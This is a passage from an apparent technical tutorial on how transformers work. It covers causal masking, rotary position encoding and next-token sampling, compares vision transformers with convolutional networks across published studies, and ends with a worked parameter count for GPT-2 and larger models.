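In a model that generates text, a token may attend to itself and to earlier tokens, but not to later ones. The rule that enforces this is the *causal mask*. Before the softmax, the layer replaces the score of every later token with minus infinity, and since e to the power of minus infinity is 0, the later token gets no weight. If the query of "is" is (0, 1), the attention weights for the whole text are:

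| Attention from | to "Paris" | to "is" | to "in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 1 | masked | masked |
| "is" | 0.20 | 0.80 | masked |
| "in" | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.28 |

The mask exists because, during training, the network receives a complete text and has to predict the next token at every position. Without the mask, information about "in" could pass to "is", and the network could copy the answer instead of predicting it.

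The mask also affects how a model processes text after training. In "the bank of the river", the vector for "bank" can't contain any information about "river" in any layer. Only the vectors for "river" and the tokens after it can combine information about both words. For the same reason, adding text at the end doesn't change the vectors of earlier tokens, so a program can store their keys and values in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

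### Position

The calculation so far doesn't depend on word order. For the text "is Paris in", the toy model would compute the same three attention weights for the same three tokens, and the same output. Li (2026) states the general result in *Position Encoding in Transformers*. If the input tokens change places, the outputs of unmasked attention change places in the same way and are otherwise identical. A causal mask provides some information about order, because later tokens can attend to more preceding tokens, but designers usually add position information explicitly.

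Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sine and cosine values to each embedding, with the values depending on the token's position. They also tried a table of position vectors that the network learned in training, and the results were nearly identical. But a learned table has no entry for positions beyond the longest text used in training.

Most current language models use *rotary encoding*, which Su, Lu and colleagues (2021) proposed in *RoFormer*. Chen, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding*, call it a core component of modern transformers for language, images and 3D data. It changes the queries and keys but not the embeddings. If we draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow, rotary encoding turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position, say 30° per token. The query of a token at position 3 then turns by 90° and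 the key of a token at position 1 by 30°, a difference of 60°. For tokens at positions 103 and 101, the difference is also 60°. Since the dot product depends only on the lengths of the two arrows and the angle between them, the score reflects how far apart the tokens are, not where they are in the text. Rotary encoding usually leaves the values unchanged, because position should affect where the information comes from and not the information itself.

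In the toy model, the dot products with the query of "in" were 2 for "Paris", 0 for "is" and 1 for "in". A rotation of 30° per token changes the score for "Paris" to 2 × cos 60° = 1 and the score for "is" to 2 × sin 30° = 1. The score for "in" stays at 1 because its distance from the query is zero. All three tokens then get a weight of one third. With only two numbers per key, position and content interfere with each other.

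Real heads often have 64 or 128 numbers per key. Rotary encoding splits them into pairs and turns each pair at its own speed. For vectors of eight numbers and the usual settings, the four pairs turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, so they complete a full turn after about 6, 63, 628 and 6,283 tokens. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) explains that the fast pairs distinguish nearby tokens, while the slow ones encode distances across long stretches of text. The slowest pair hardly turns between neighbouring tokens, so its contribution to their score depends almost entirely on content.

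Su and colleagues argue that rotary encoding makes the connection between tokens weaken with distance, which suits language. Li objects that this is only a tendency across many pairs of queries and keys and doesn't hold for every pair. For example, with a rotation of 30° per token, the query (1, 0) and the key (2, 0) have a score of 2 at distance zero, −2 at six tokens and 2 again at twelve, which supports Li's objection.

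Rotary encoding can be computed for any position, but a model may still fail on texts longer than those it was trained on. Llama 2, a language model that Meta trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, has 128 numbers per head. Li reports a calculation that 36 of these numbers belong to pairs that rotate too slowly to complete a full turn within that length. In a longer text, these pairs reach angles that never occurred in training. Position interpolation addresses this by scaling the positions of the long text down to the old range. To extend a model from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, for example, it counts each token as one sixteenth of a step. The model then needs only a little further training, but neighbouring tokens become harder to tell apart, and performance on short texts drops somewhat.

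### The residual stream and the feed-forward block

The toy model without rotation produced the attention output (0.86, 0.42). The output grid of the head converts these two numbers into a vector of four, in this case simply (0.86, 0.42, 0, 0), and the layer adds it to the embedding of "in":

(0, 0, 1, 0) + (0.86, 0.42, 0, 0) = (0.86, 0.42, 1, 0).

This running vector is the token's *residual stream*. Every step of every layer computes something from it and adds the result back, as in the residual connections of a ResNet. Elhage and colleagues point out that the residual stream after any layer is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all layers so far. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it, and they found hints that some neurons and heads do this by adding the negative of an earlier result.

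The next step is the *feed-forward block*, a small fully connected network with one hidden layer. It processes each token separately, with the same weights at every position. Vaswani and colleagues note that one can also describe it as two convolutions with filters of width 1. In their smaller model, the hidden layer has 2,048 neurons, four times the length of the residual stream. One neuron is enough for the toy model:

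h = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2x₃ − 2)

For "in", this gives 0.860 − 0.424 + 2 − 2 = 0.436. The block multiplies h by 4 and adds the result to the fourth number, which was 0, so the residual stream is now (0.86, 0.42, 1, 1.74). The neuron gives 0 at the other two positions, "Paris" and "is", and also at "in" if the text is only "is in". It is active when the current token is "in" and attention has brought information from "Paris", so the fourth number represents "France". Here attention combines information from different positions, and the feed-forward block computes a new feature from it. Real models rarely divide the work this cleanly, and Elhage and colleagues report that they had much less success in understanding feed-forward blocks than attention heads.

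The ReLU matters here for the same reason as in the XOR network. Once the attention weights are fixed, the output of attention is a weighted average of the values, and repeated averaging tends to make the vectors of different tokens more alike. In *On the Necessity of Attention-FFN Split in Vision Transformers*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small image transformers without feed-forward blocks. One such network classified small photographs into ten categories with 78.3% accuracy. Adding a nonlinear activation function inside the attention step, with no extra parameters, raised this to 84.0%.

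They then compared networks built only from this combined step with standard transformers of similar size. The combined design did better in small models, but the difference was marginal in larger ones. This suggests that a transformer needs nonlinear steps but doesn't necessarily need to alternate strictly between two kinds of block, although the experiments covered only image classification.

A full-size model repeats the pair of blocks many times. GPT-3 has 96 layers and DeepSeek V3 has 61. Each layer has its own weights and computes its queries, keys and values from vectors that earlier layers have changed. In a second layer of the toy model, the key of "in" could depend on the "France" result, so the queries of later tokens could match it. Real layers also rescale the vectors with the normalisation described earlier. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, explains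 that the original transformer normalised after each block, whereas GPT-2 and most later models normalise before it, which gives better-behaved gradients at the start of training. Despite such changes, Raschka finds recent open models surprisingly similar in structure to GPT-2 (2019).

### From scores to the next token

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by another grid of weights, which has one output vector for each token in the vocabulary. The results are scores, also known as logits, and a softmax turns them into probabilities. The toy model's last step gives:

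| Token | Output vector | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "France" | (0, 0, 0, 2) | 3.49 | 74% |
| "the" | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 17% |
| "Paris" | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.86 | 5% |
| "is" | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0.42 | 3% |
| "in" | (0, 0, −2, 0) | −2 | 0.3% |

Skipping the layer shows how much it contributes. If the model scored the embedding of "in" directly, "the" would get 70% and "France" about 10%. A transformer without layers can only use the current token, so the best it can do is learn which tokens most often follow it, as "Obama" follows "Barack" in an example from Elhage and colleagues. Models with layers also have this direct route from embedding to output, because the embedding remains part of the sum.

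The network's computation ends with the probabilities. The program around it then picks a token, either by always taking the most likely one or by drawing at random, which is called *sampling*. With sampling, "France" comes up in 74 of 100 cases on average. The program can change these odds by dividing all scores by a setting called temperature before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "France" rises to 94%, and at 2 it falls to 49%. Many programs also exclude unlikely tokens before drawing. The same network with the same weights can therefore give different answers to the same question.

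The program adds the chosen token to the end of the text and runs the network again. If the token was "France", the next forward pass predicts what follows "Paris is in France". The loop continues until the model produces a token that marks the end of the text or the program reaches a length limit.

### Planning an answer and learning from a conversation

In the loop above, each forward pass gives probabilities for one token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 passes. The program has no complete draft of the answer to display. If the program had happened to pick "the" instead of "France", the next passes would have had to continue from "Paris is in the", perhaps with "north of France". The model can correct an earlier statement by writing more text, but it can't take back a token.

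Some of the network's computation does concern words beyond the next one. Whether to write "a" or "an" depends on the word after it, so a model that predicts "an" well must already have some information about what is likely to follow. Training also encourages this more generally, because later tokens attend to the keys and values of earlier ones, so the gradient from a prediction late in the text also changes how the network processes the beginning. Researchers have to examine a given model's activations to find out how far ahead this preparation reaches.

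In ordinary use, a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, although many people believe they change. Only the text gets longer. Suppose a user writes that in her novel Paris is in Texas, and later asks where Paris is. The earlier sentence is still in the input, so attention can bring "Texas" to the position where the answer begins. Some of this ability comes from *induction heads*, attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. In a new conversation without that sentence, the same network would answer "France". A company may later train a new version of the model on stored conversations, but that is a separate process that produces different weights.

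### What the transformer replaced

Before 2017, recurrent networks dominated translation, and many had an added attention mechanism for looking up parts of the source sentence. Some newer systems used convolution instead of recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues removed both and kept attention and feed-forward blocks.

The main gain was faster training. A recurrent layer can't compute its state for the thousandth token before it has the state for the 999th, so it needs a thousand steps in a row, however many processors are available. A transformer layer computes the queries, keys and values of all tokens at once, and then all the attention weights at once. The layers still have to run one after another, but their number doesn't grow with the text. The causal mask also lets the network train on every prediction in a text during a single forward pass. The text "Paris is in France" provides three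 predictions: "is" from "Paris", "in" from "Paris is", and "France" from "Paris is in". This works because the correct tokens are known in advance. When the model generates new text, it has to produce each token before it can predict the next, so generation remains sequential.

Attention also lets information pass between any two tokens in one step, however far apart they are. Between distant tokens, a recurrent network would need many steps and a convolutional network many layers. But the number of query–key pairs in attention grows with the square of the text's length.

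On a standard test of English–German translation, Vaswani and colleagues' larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. The best earlier result was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that used more than three times as much computation in training. The transformer trained in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. The result showed that good translation doesn't require recurrence, but not how well the design would work at the size of today's models.

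### Encoders, decoders and models with both

The original transformer has two halves. The *encoder* processes the source sentence without a causal mask, so every token can attend to every other. The *decoder* generates the translation one token at a time, with a causal mask. It also has a second kind of attention, whose queries come from the translation so far and whose keys and values come from the encoder, so every new token has access to the whole source sentence.

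Later designers found that each half is useful on its own:

| Type | Tokens that each token can attend to | Example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder only | All tokens in the text | BERT | Classifying or searching texts |
| Decoder only | Itself and earlier tokens | GPT models | Generating text |
| Encoder–decoder | All input tokens; for the output, the earlier output tokens as well | The original transformer | Translation, speech recognition |

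In an encoder, the vector for "bank" in "the bank of the river" can include information from "river", which helps when the task is to represent a finished text. Developers train BERT-style models by hiding some tokens and having the network fill them in, because predicting the next token would be trivial when that token is visible. Most chatbots are based on decoder-only models. The name is a little misleading, since these models have no encoder output to decode. They process the user's question and their own answer as a single text.

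### Images and sound as tokens

Attention works on any collection of vectors, so it can be applied to an image, which is a grid rather than a sequence. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a nearly unchanged transformer encoder can classify photographs. This *vision transformer* treats square patches of the image as tokens. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens.

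Each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies them by a matrix of weights to get the patch's embedding, whereas a text model looks up each token's embedding in a table. This step is equivalent to a convolution with 16×16 filters and a stride of 16. The network then adds a learned position vector to each patch's embedding and inserts one extra token that doesn't represent any part of the image. Attention and feed-forward blocks follow, as for text but without a causal mask. After the last layer, the extra token's vector should summarise the image, and a small classifier turns it into scores for the categories.

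Using single pixels as tokens would take far too much computation. The picture has 50,176 pixels, so each attention head would have to compare about 2.5 billion pairs, versus 38,416 for 196 patches. Smaller patches preserve more precise positions, but halving their width and height gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs.

The architecture contains little information about how images work. Patch 1 and patch 15 touch, because the second row starts with patch 15, but the position vectors don't initially encode this. The network has to learn from training images which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues tried position vectors that encode rows and columns separately and found no significant improvement. A larger picture has more patches than the trained network has position vectors, so the researchers interpolated the missing vectors from the old ones according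 to their place in the image.

Language models commonly accept images in much the same way. A vision transformer turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small additional network converts these to the length that the language model uses for its embeddings. The converted vectors go into the sequence between the embeddings of the surrounding text, and the layers treat them like any other tokens. When someone asks about the colour of a car, the tokens of the question can attend directly to the patches that show it, rather than to a written description of the picture.

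Sound needs an extra step, in which a program cuts the recording into short, overlapping slices and measures how strong each pitch is in every slice. With one slice every 10 milliseconds, half a minute of speech gives 3,000 slices. A convolutional layer with a stride of 2 can halve this number before a transformer encoder processes the result. The language model receives the encoder's vectors in the same way as those of image patches. Other systems convert sounds or image patches into entries of a fixed list, like the tokens of a text. The model can then also predict such entries, and a separate network turns them back into sound or pictures.

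## Comparing the two families fairly

Convolutional networks and vision transformers can both sort photographs into categories, so most direct comparisons of the two families use images.

### Fixed weights and computed weights

For a row of numbers x, a convolution with a filter three wide computes

yᵢ = w₋₁xᵢ₋₁ + w₀xᵢ + w₁xᵢ₊₁,

where the weights w stay fixed after training. Attention computes

yᵢ = aᵢ₁v₁ + aᵢ₂v₂ + … + aᵢₙvₙ,

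where n is the number of positions in the whole row, v₁ to vₙ are the values, and the attention weights a depend on x.

Take a row of three numbers and compute the output for the middle one. The convolution has the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. In the attention layer, each number serves as its own query, key and value. The left number then rises from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4:

| Input | Convolution weights | Convolution output | Attention weights | Attention output |
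|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 1.58 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 | 3.79 |

The convolution always gives the left number a quarter of the weight, so each rise of 2 adds 0.5 to the output. With attention, a larger number on the left also gets more of the weight, so the first rise adds 1.0 to the output and the second adds 2.2.

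Some designs combine the short reach of a convolution with attention's use of weights computed from the input. Liu and colleagues cite a proof that attention within a small window is equivalent to a depthwise convolution whose weights change with the position and the input.

### What each design assumes

Every layer of a convolutional network is built on the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that the same patterns recur across an image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that in a vision transformer, only the feed-forward blocks work locally and treat all positions alike. Attention covers the whole image from the first layer.

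If a photograph shifts by 16 pixels, the width of one patch, the content of each patch moves to the next patch and gets the same embedding, but the transformer adds a different position vector. If the photograph shifts by 8 pixels, each patch contains half of one old patch and half of another, so the embeddings change as well. The transformer has to learn from examples that the original and both shifted photographs show the same thing.

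In *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper*, Walton (2025) gives QR codes as an example of images that don't fit the assumptions of convolution, because neighbouring squares don't help to predict one another.

A transformer can also learn to act as a convolution. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi proved this in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers* (2020). For a 3×3 filter, the construction uses nine attention heads, one for each cell of the filter. The first head always attends to the patch above and to the left of the current one, the second to the patch directly above, and so on. This is possible if the attention scores depend on the relative position of two patches. In an image of 196 patches, a score 10 points above all the others gives the chosen patch 99% of the weight. Each head then multiplies the content of its chosen patch by the filter weights for its cell, and the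 layer adds the nine results, as a convolution does.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. After training, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found some heads in the early layers that attended only to nearby patches, alongside others that attended to most of the image. Networks that first processed the image with a ResNet had fewer of these local heads, so the heads may serve the same function as early convolutions. A vision transformer can therefore learn much of what is built into a convolutional network, but it needs data to do so.

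Training methods can supply assumptions too. If developers crop each training photograph at a random place, the network learns that an object's exact position doesn't matter. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) calls an architecture's assumptions "hard" priors and those that come from such changes to the training images "soft" priors. A comparison of two architectures can easily measure the soft priors instead of the hard ones.

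### How to set up a comparison

To find out what the architecture contributes, everything else should be as equal as possible:

1. Train both networks on the same images, and remove any copies of the test images.
2. Give both the same amount of computation, and state how you measured it. The smallest ConvNeXt and a transformer of similar size both need about 4.5 billion multiplications per image. Liu and colleagues found the ConvNeXt 2% faster on one graphics processor, but 47% faster on a newer one with different software settings.
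3. Use a modern training recipe for both, but not necessarily the same one. Liu and colleagues averaged the weights over the course of training, which reduced overfitting in their larger ConvNeXts. The same technique severely harmed networks with batch normalisation, the kind that older convolutional networks use.
4. Spend equal effort on tuning, for example by trying the same number of step sizes for each network.
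5. Choose a strong, recent design from each family.
6. Repeat the training with different random starts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the accuracy of a small network typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points between runs, so a difference of that size means little.

Few published comparisons meet all six conditions.

### Three comparisons on photographs

Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that their largest vision transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, compared with 87.5% for the best ResNet. Training took 2,500 core-days on Google's TPU v3 chips for the transformer and 9,900 for the ResNet. They warned that the training schedule and other settings could partly explain this difference, so they ran a controlled study of seven ResNets, six transformers and five hybrids of the two, all trained on the same 303 million labelled images. The transformers needed two to four times less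 computation than the ResNets to reach the same average accuracy on five other image collections. Hybrids did slightly better than pure transformers at small sizes, but this advantage disappeared in larger models.

The order reversed when the models were trained only on the smaller ImageNet dataset, which has 1.3 million images. ResNets did better, and the large transformer did worse than the smaller one. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 and a slightly faster transformer on random subsets of the 303 million images. The transformer did much worse than the ResNet with 9 million images and better with 90 million or more. This fits the idea that built-in assumptions can make up for having less data.

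The study matches data and computation well. Its ResNets used newer normalisation and a training method that worked slightly better for them than the usual one, but their basic design dated from 2015. The results show that a transformer can beat a ResNet, which isn't enough to establish that attention beats convolution.

Liu and colleagues addressed this problem with ConvNeXt. The changes described earlier brought their modified ResNet to 81.4% accuracy. Changing the type of normalisation and adding separate layers to shrink the grid then raised this to 82.0%. Swin-T, a transformer with about the same number of parameters and multiplications, reached 81.3%. At a larger size the gap was narrower, with ConvNeXt at 83.8% and Swin at 83.5%. Swin transformers compute attention within windows of 7×7 patches and shrink the grid in stages, so they share some of the assumptions of convolutional networks.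 Liu and colleagues also built versions of ConvNeXt without the shrinking stages, to match ordinary vision transformers. At three sizes, these versions scored 79.7%, 82.0% and 82.6%, and the transformers scored 79.8%, 81.8% and 82.6%.

Liu and colleagues chose ConvNeXt's design changes by their effect on ImageNet accuracy, so part of its small lead over Swin may reflect extra tuning. Tuning less easily explains the near-ties, which suggest that most of the gap between ResNets and transformers came from the training recipe and from design details that also work without attention.

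It remained possible that transformers would pull ahead with far more data. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, tested this with NFNets, a family of purely convolutional networks from 2021. They trained them on about 4 billion labelled images and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on ImageNet. For the comparison, they took the accuracies of transformers from other publications and estimated how long the same training would take on their own chips:

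| Model | Family | Training images before fine-tuning | TPU-v4 core hours | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 4 billion | 110,000 | 90.4% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 120,000 (estimate) | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 130,000 (estimate) | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 3 billion | 280,000 (estimate) | 90.45% |

With similar amounts of computation, the two families performed equally well. The best NFNet without extra training images had reached only 86.8% accuracy, so the convolutional network also benefited greatly from more data. Each tenfold increase in computation reduced its loss by the same factor, a pattern already known from language models.

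The match is not exact. The data differed somewhat, the computation figures for the transformers are estimates, and the NFNets were designed for TPU-v4 chips and run less well on others. Differences of 0.1 or 0.2 points also mean little when the results come from separate research groups. Smith and colleagues conclude cautiously that there is "no strong evidence" that pretrained transformers do better when evaluated fairly. They consider data and computation the most important factors for any sensibly designed model.

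If accuracy is about equal, transformers must have spread so widely partly for other reasons. Smith and colleagues mention that similar components can handle several kinds of input, such as text and images. Liu and colleagues expect transformers to be more flexible in systems that combine text and images.

### Little data and unfamiliar data

Recent comparisons have moved from classifying photographs to other tasks. *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (Kaya, Bilik and Stainvas, 2025) compares networks on estimating how far one image is rotated and shifted relative to another. All the networks had already been trained at large scale on other tasks, and the researchers attached the same type of output layers to each. The most comparable pair comes from CLIP, a system OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One is a transformer with 86.5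 million parameters and the other a ResNet with 87.2 million, and both learned from the same 400 million captioned images.

The transformer was more accurate when there were many training examples for the new task, but the two families performed about equally when there were few (the smallest set had 32). So an advantage in accuracy can depend on the amount of data for the new task, even when the networks share the same earlier training. In a second task, using pairs of photographs from two cameras, transformers also generalised better to a collection they had not been trained on. But those networks differed in size and earlier training, so this result is weaker evidence about architecture.

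*Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) compares a convolutional network of 95 million parameters with a transformer of 97 million, using the same system to detect objects in aerial images. The convolutional version scored 11 points higher on a standard measure of detection accuracy, although the transformer trained 15% faster. The study attributes the accuracy gap to the transformer's need for more data. But the training settings may also have suited the convolutional network better, and a comparison of only two networks can't separate these explanations.

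These results favour convolutional networks when training images are scarce and no suitable pretrained transformer is available. With plenty of data, or a well-trained model of either kind to start from, the choice of family matters less, and it makes sense to test both on the actual task.

### Do convolutional networks see texture and transformers see shape?

Besides accuracy, researchers compare which features of an image the two families rely on. Many believe that convolutional networks recognise a cat by its fur and transformers by its outline.

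The first half of this belief goes back to *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2019), which used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. For example, if an image has the shape of a boat and the texture of a chair, a label of "boat" or "chair" shows which of the two the network followed. Convolutional networks mostly followed the texture, whereas people mostly followed the shape. Later studies found a weaker preference for texture in vision transformers.

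In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise three objections to the design. The "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, so the image contained much more texture than shape. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A more basic problem is that a network's choice between conflicting features doesn't show which ones it needs in ordinary photographs. It may follow a texture because the texture is conspicuous, and still recognise most objects without it.

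Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one kind of feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories and changed each in four ways:

- To disrupt the overall shape, they cut the picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but mostly preserves edges.
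- To remove colour, they converted the picture to greyscale.

Twenty people also classified the pictures, after seeing each for a fifth of a second. They chose from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons. The table shows the accuracy on the changed pictures as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals:

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
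|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| ConvNeXt | 94 | 61 | 91 | 96 |
| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| ViT (transformer) | 93 | 64 | 92 | 98 |
| DeiT (transformer) | 94 | 73 | 93 | 97 |
| Swin (transformer) | 92 | 71 | 91 | 94 |
| CLIP ViT (transformer) | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

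The ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy when Burgert and colleagues reduced texture, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape. This suggests that the network depends mainly on small pieces of outline. But by their measurements, the smoothing filter leaves about half of the texture, while the 6×6 shuffle leaves less than a fifth of the shape. Because the two treatments differ in strength, the accuracy figures can't show exactly how much more the network relies on shape.

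Comparisons within a column don't have this problem, because every network saw the same changed pictures. A modern training recipe raised the figure for local shape from 28% to 62% in the same ResNet-50 architecture, almost matching the ordinary vision transformer's 64%. The ViT, DeiT and CLIP networks have the same number of parameters and nearly the same design but were trained differently, and their figures range from 64% to 76%. The CLIP network, which learned from captions, came closest to the human results.

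Architecture may still play a part. EfficientNet and two other convolutional networks, all with modern training, kept only 22% to 44% of their accuracy when local shape was disrupted. But the transformers in the table have about 87 million parameters and the convolutional networks have 30 million or fewer, so size could also explain some of the difference. Most of the networks were ready-made and had been trained with different recipes. Some recipes cover or replace parts of the training pictures, which may have prepared the networks for shuffled pictures.

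The training data can change what a network relies on even when the architecture and training recipe stay the same. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on three kinds of images. The networks trained on ordinary photographs relied mostly on local shape, those trained on medical images more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images more on texture.

Oh and colleagues provide an even closer comparison. They imaged the same slices of prostate tissue twice, once with infrared light and once as colour pictures after staining, and trained a ResNet-50 on each set to detect tumours. They then distorted colour, texture or shape in the test images and measured how much the network's predictions changed. With the stained images, each of the three features accounted for more than 20% of the total change. With the infrared images, colour accounted for 79%, shape for 20% and texture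 for 1%. (In infrared images, "colour" means the strength of the signal at ten wavelengths.)

To check this, Oh and colleagues averaged away all spatial detail, reducing each infrared image to ten numbers, and retrained the network. Its accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, while the same treatment lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points. The infrared network made almost no effective use of the usual convolutional assumptions about neighbouring pixels that were built into it.

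The infrared images did contain useful spatial detail. When another network converted them into artificial stained images, a ResNet-50 trained on those images detected tumours with 83.2% accuracy, compared with 76.4% for the original infrared images. A network can therefore learn a solution that ignores its architecture's inductive bias if the data make another solution easier to learn.

Comparisons with the human brain also suggest that training matters more than architecture. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026) describes a study by Conwell and colleagues (2024), who tested how well networks predict activity in the brain's visual areas. Convolutional networks and transformers did about equally well when their training was matched, and the training task and images had a larger effect.

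### Altered images

A network used in a car or a hospital will meet blurred, noisy or unusual images. Studies disagree about which family copes better with them, partly because they compare different members of each family. Liu and colleagues report results for four networks of similar size:

| Network | Family | Error on corrupted images (lower is better) | Accuracy on sketches | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
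|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 76.7 | 24.1% | 0.0% |
| Swin-T | Transformer | 62.0 | 29.1% | 21.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | Convolutional | 53.2 | 33.8% | 24.2% |
| RVT-S | Transformer | 49.4 | 34.7% | 25.7% |

The first column of results gives each network's error on images corrupted by changes such as noise and blur, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100. Comparing only the first two networks suggests that transformers are more robust, while comparing Swin-T with ConvNeXt-T suggests the opposite. Adding RVT-S, a transformer designed for robustness, puts a transformer ahead again. The larger ConvNeXt-B and RVT-B have the same error on corrupted images, 46.8.

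The ResNet scores zero on ImageNet-A because the test's creators collected photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified wrongly. Training data also matter a great deal. ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 36.7% to 62.3% when it trained on about 14 million images instead of 1.2 million and also received larger pictures. No difference between families in the table is nearly as large, except those involving the old ResNet.

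The choice of measure can also change which network looks more robust. Some studies report accuracy on altered images, and others report the share of its original accuracy that a network loses. Suppose one network falls from 80% to 60% and another from 76% to 58%. The first loses 25% of its accuracy and the second about 24%, so the second counts as more robust by the share lost, even though the first still gets more of the altered images right.

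Robustness also varies within a family. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, trained small vision transformers with three types of position information and without any. All three types helped the networks cope with blur and strong JPEG compression, and the choice of type mattered less than having position information at all. Networks that had position vectors but received the patches in a new random order at every training step were also fragile. This may be because reliable positions give the network information it can still use when the content of the patches is damaged. These results come from one preprint on networks with 22 million parameters and images from 100 categories, so they may not hold for large models.

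Mannes also summarises earlier work in which transformers were more robust than convolutional networks to some spatial changes but more sensitive to changes in texture. Anyone claiming that one family is "more robust" therefore needs to specify at least the type of change, the measure of robustness, and how the networks were trained.

### Adversarial examples

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network makes a mistake. Resistance to random noise gives little protection against such inputs.

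Suppose a network's score for "cat" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, where each number lies between 0 and 1 and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker lowers every number with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every number with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but together they lower it by about 15. Random changes of the same size typically move the score by only about 0.04, because some raise it and others lower it, so they mostly cancel out.

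Many real networks behave almost like simple weighted sums when the changes to the input are very small. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but a gradient can also show how the score depends on each pixel. An attacker with access to the network can compute this gradient for either a convolutional network or a transformer.

One way to describe the danger is the *Lipschitz constant*, the worst-case sensitivity of a network's output to small changes in its input (Luo, 2025, *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*). If the constant is K, moving the input by a distance d can move the output by at most K × d, so a small constant guarantees that small changes have small effects. The constant depends on the trained weights as well as the architecture. Testing with ordinary or randomly altered images doesn't measure it, because the worst case may be very rare.

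Adversaries can also exploit a network by creating situations it handles badly, without altering pixels. Tseng and colleagues found that replacing convolutions with a transformer did not protect Go programs from opponents trained to exploit their weaknesses.

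## Estimating a model's size, computing cost and memory

Comparing models fairly requires knowing their size and how much computation they use. For a transformer, anyone can estimate both from a few published figures: the number of layers, the width of the residual stream, the size of the vocabulary and the number of training tokens.

### Counting parameters

GPT-2 small, the smallest of the GPT-2 language models OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers and a residual stream of 768 numbers, a length called the model's *width*, or d. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and a text can have up to 1,024 tokens.

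| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 50,257 × 768 | 38,597,376 |
| Position vectors | 1,024 × 768 | 786,432 |
| Queries, keys and values | 12 × 3 × 768² | 21,233,664 |
| Attention output | 12 × 768² | 7,077,888 |
| Feed-forward blocks | 12 × 2 × 768 × 3,072 | 56,623,104 |
| Biases and normalisation | | 121,344 |
| Total | | 124,439,808 |

Each layer has 12d² weights, where d is the width of the residual stream: 3d² for queries, keys and values, d² for the attention output, and 8d² for the feed-forward block, whose hidden layer is 4d wide. The number of heads doesn't change the total, because the width is divided among them. GPT-2 reuses its embedding table to produce the scores for the next token. With a separate output matrix, it would have 163 million parameters.

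For large models, the total number of parameters is often close to 12d² times the number of layers, where d is the width. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, which gives 174 billion parameters, and its official size is 175 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers of width 16,384, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which gives 406 billion.

This match is partly luck. Llama's layers have fewer weights for keys and values than GPT-2's and more in the feed-forward block, and these differences almost cancel out in the 405B model. They don't cancel out in the smaller Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers of width 4,096. For that model, the rule gives 6.4 billion parameters, whereas a full count gives 7.0 billion in the layers and another 1.05 billion in the two vocabulary grids.

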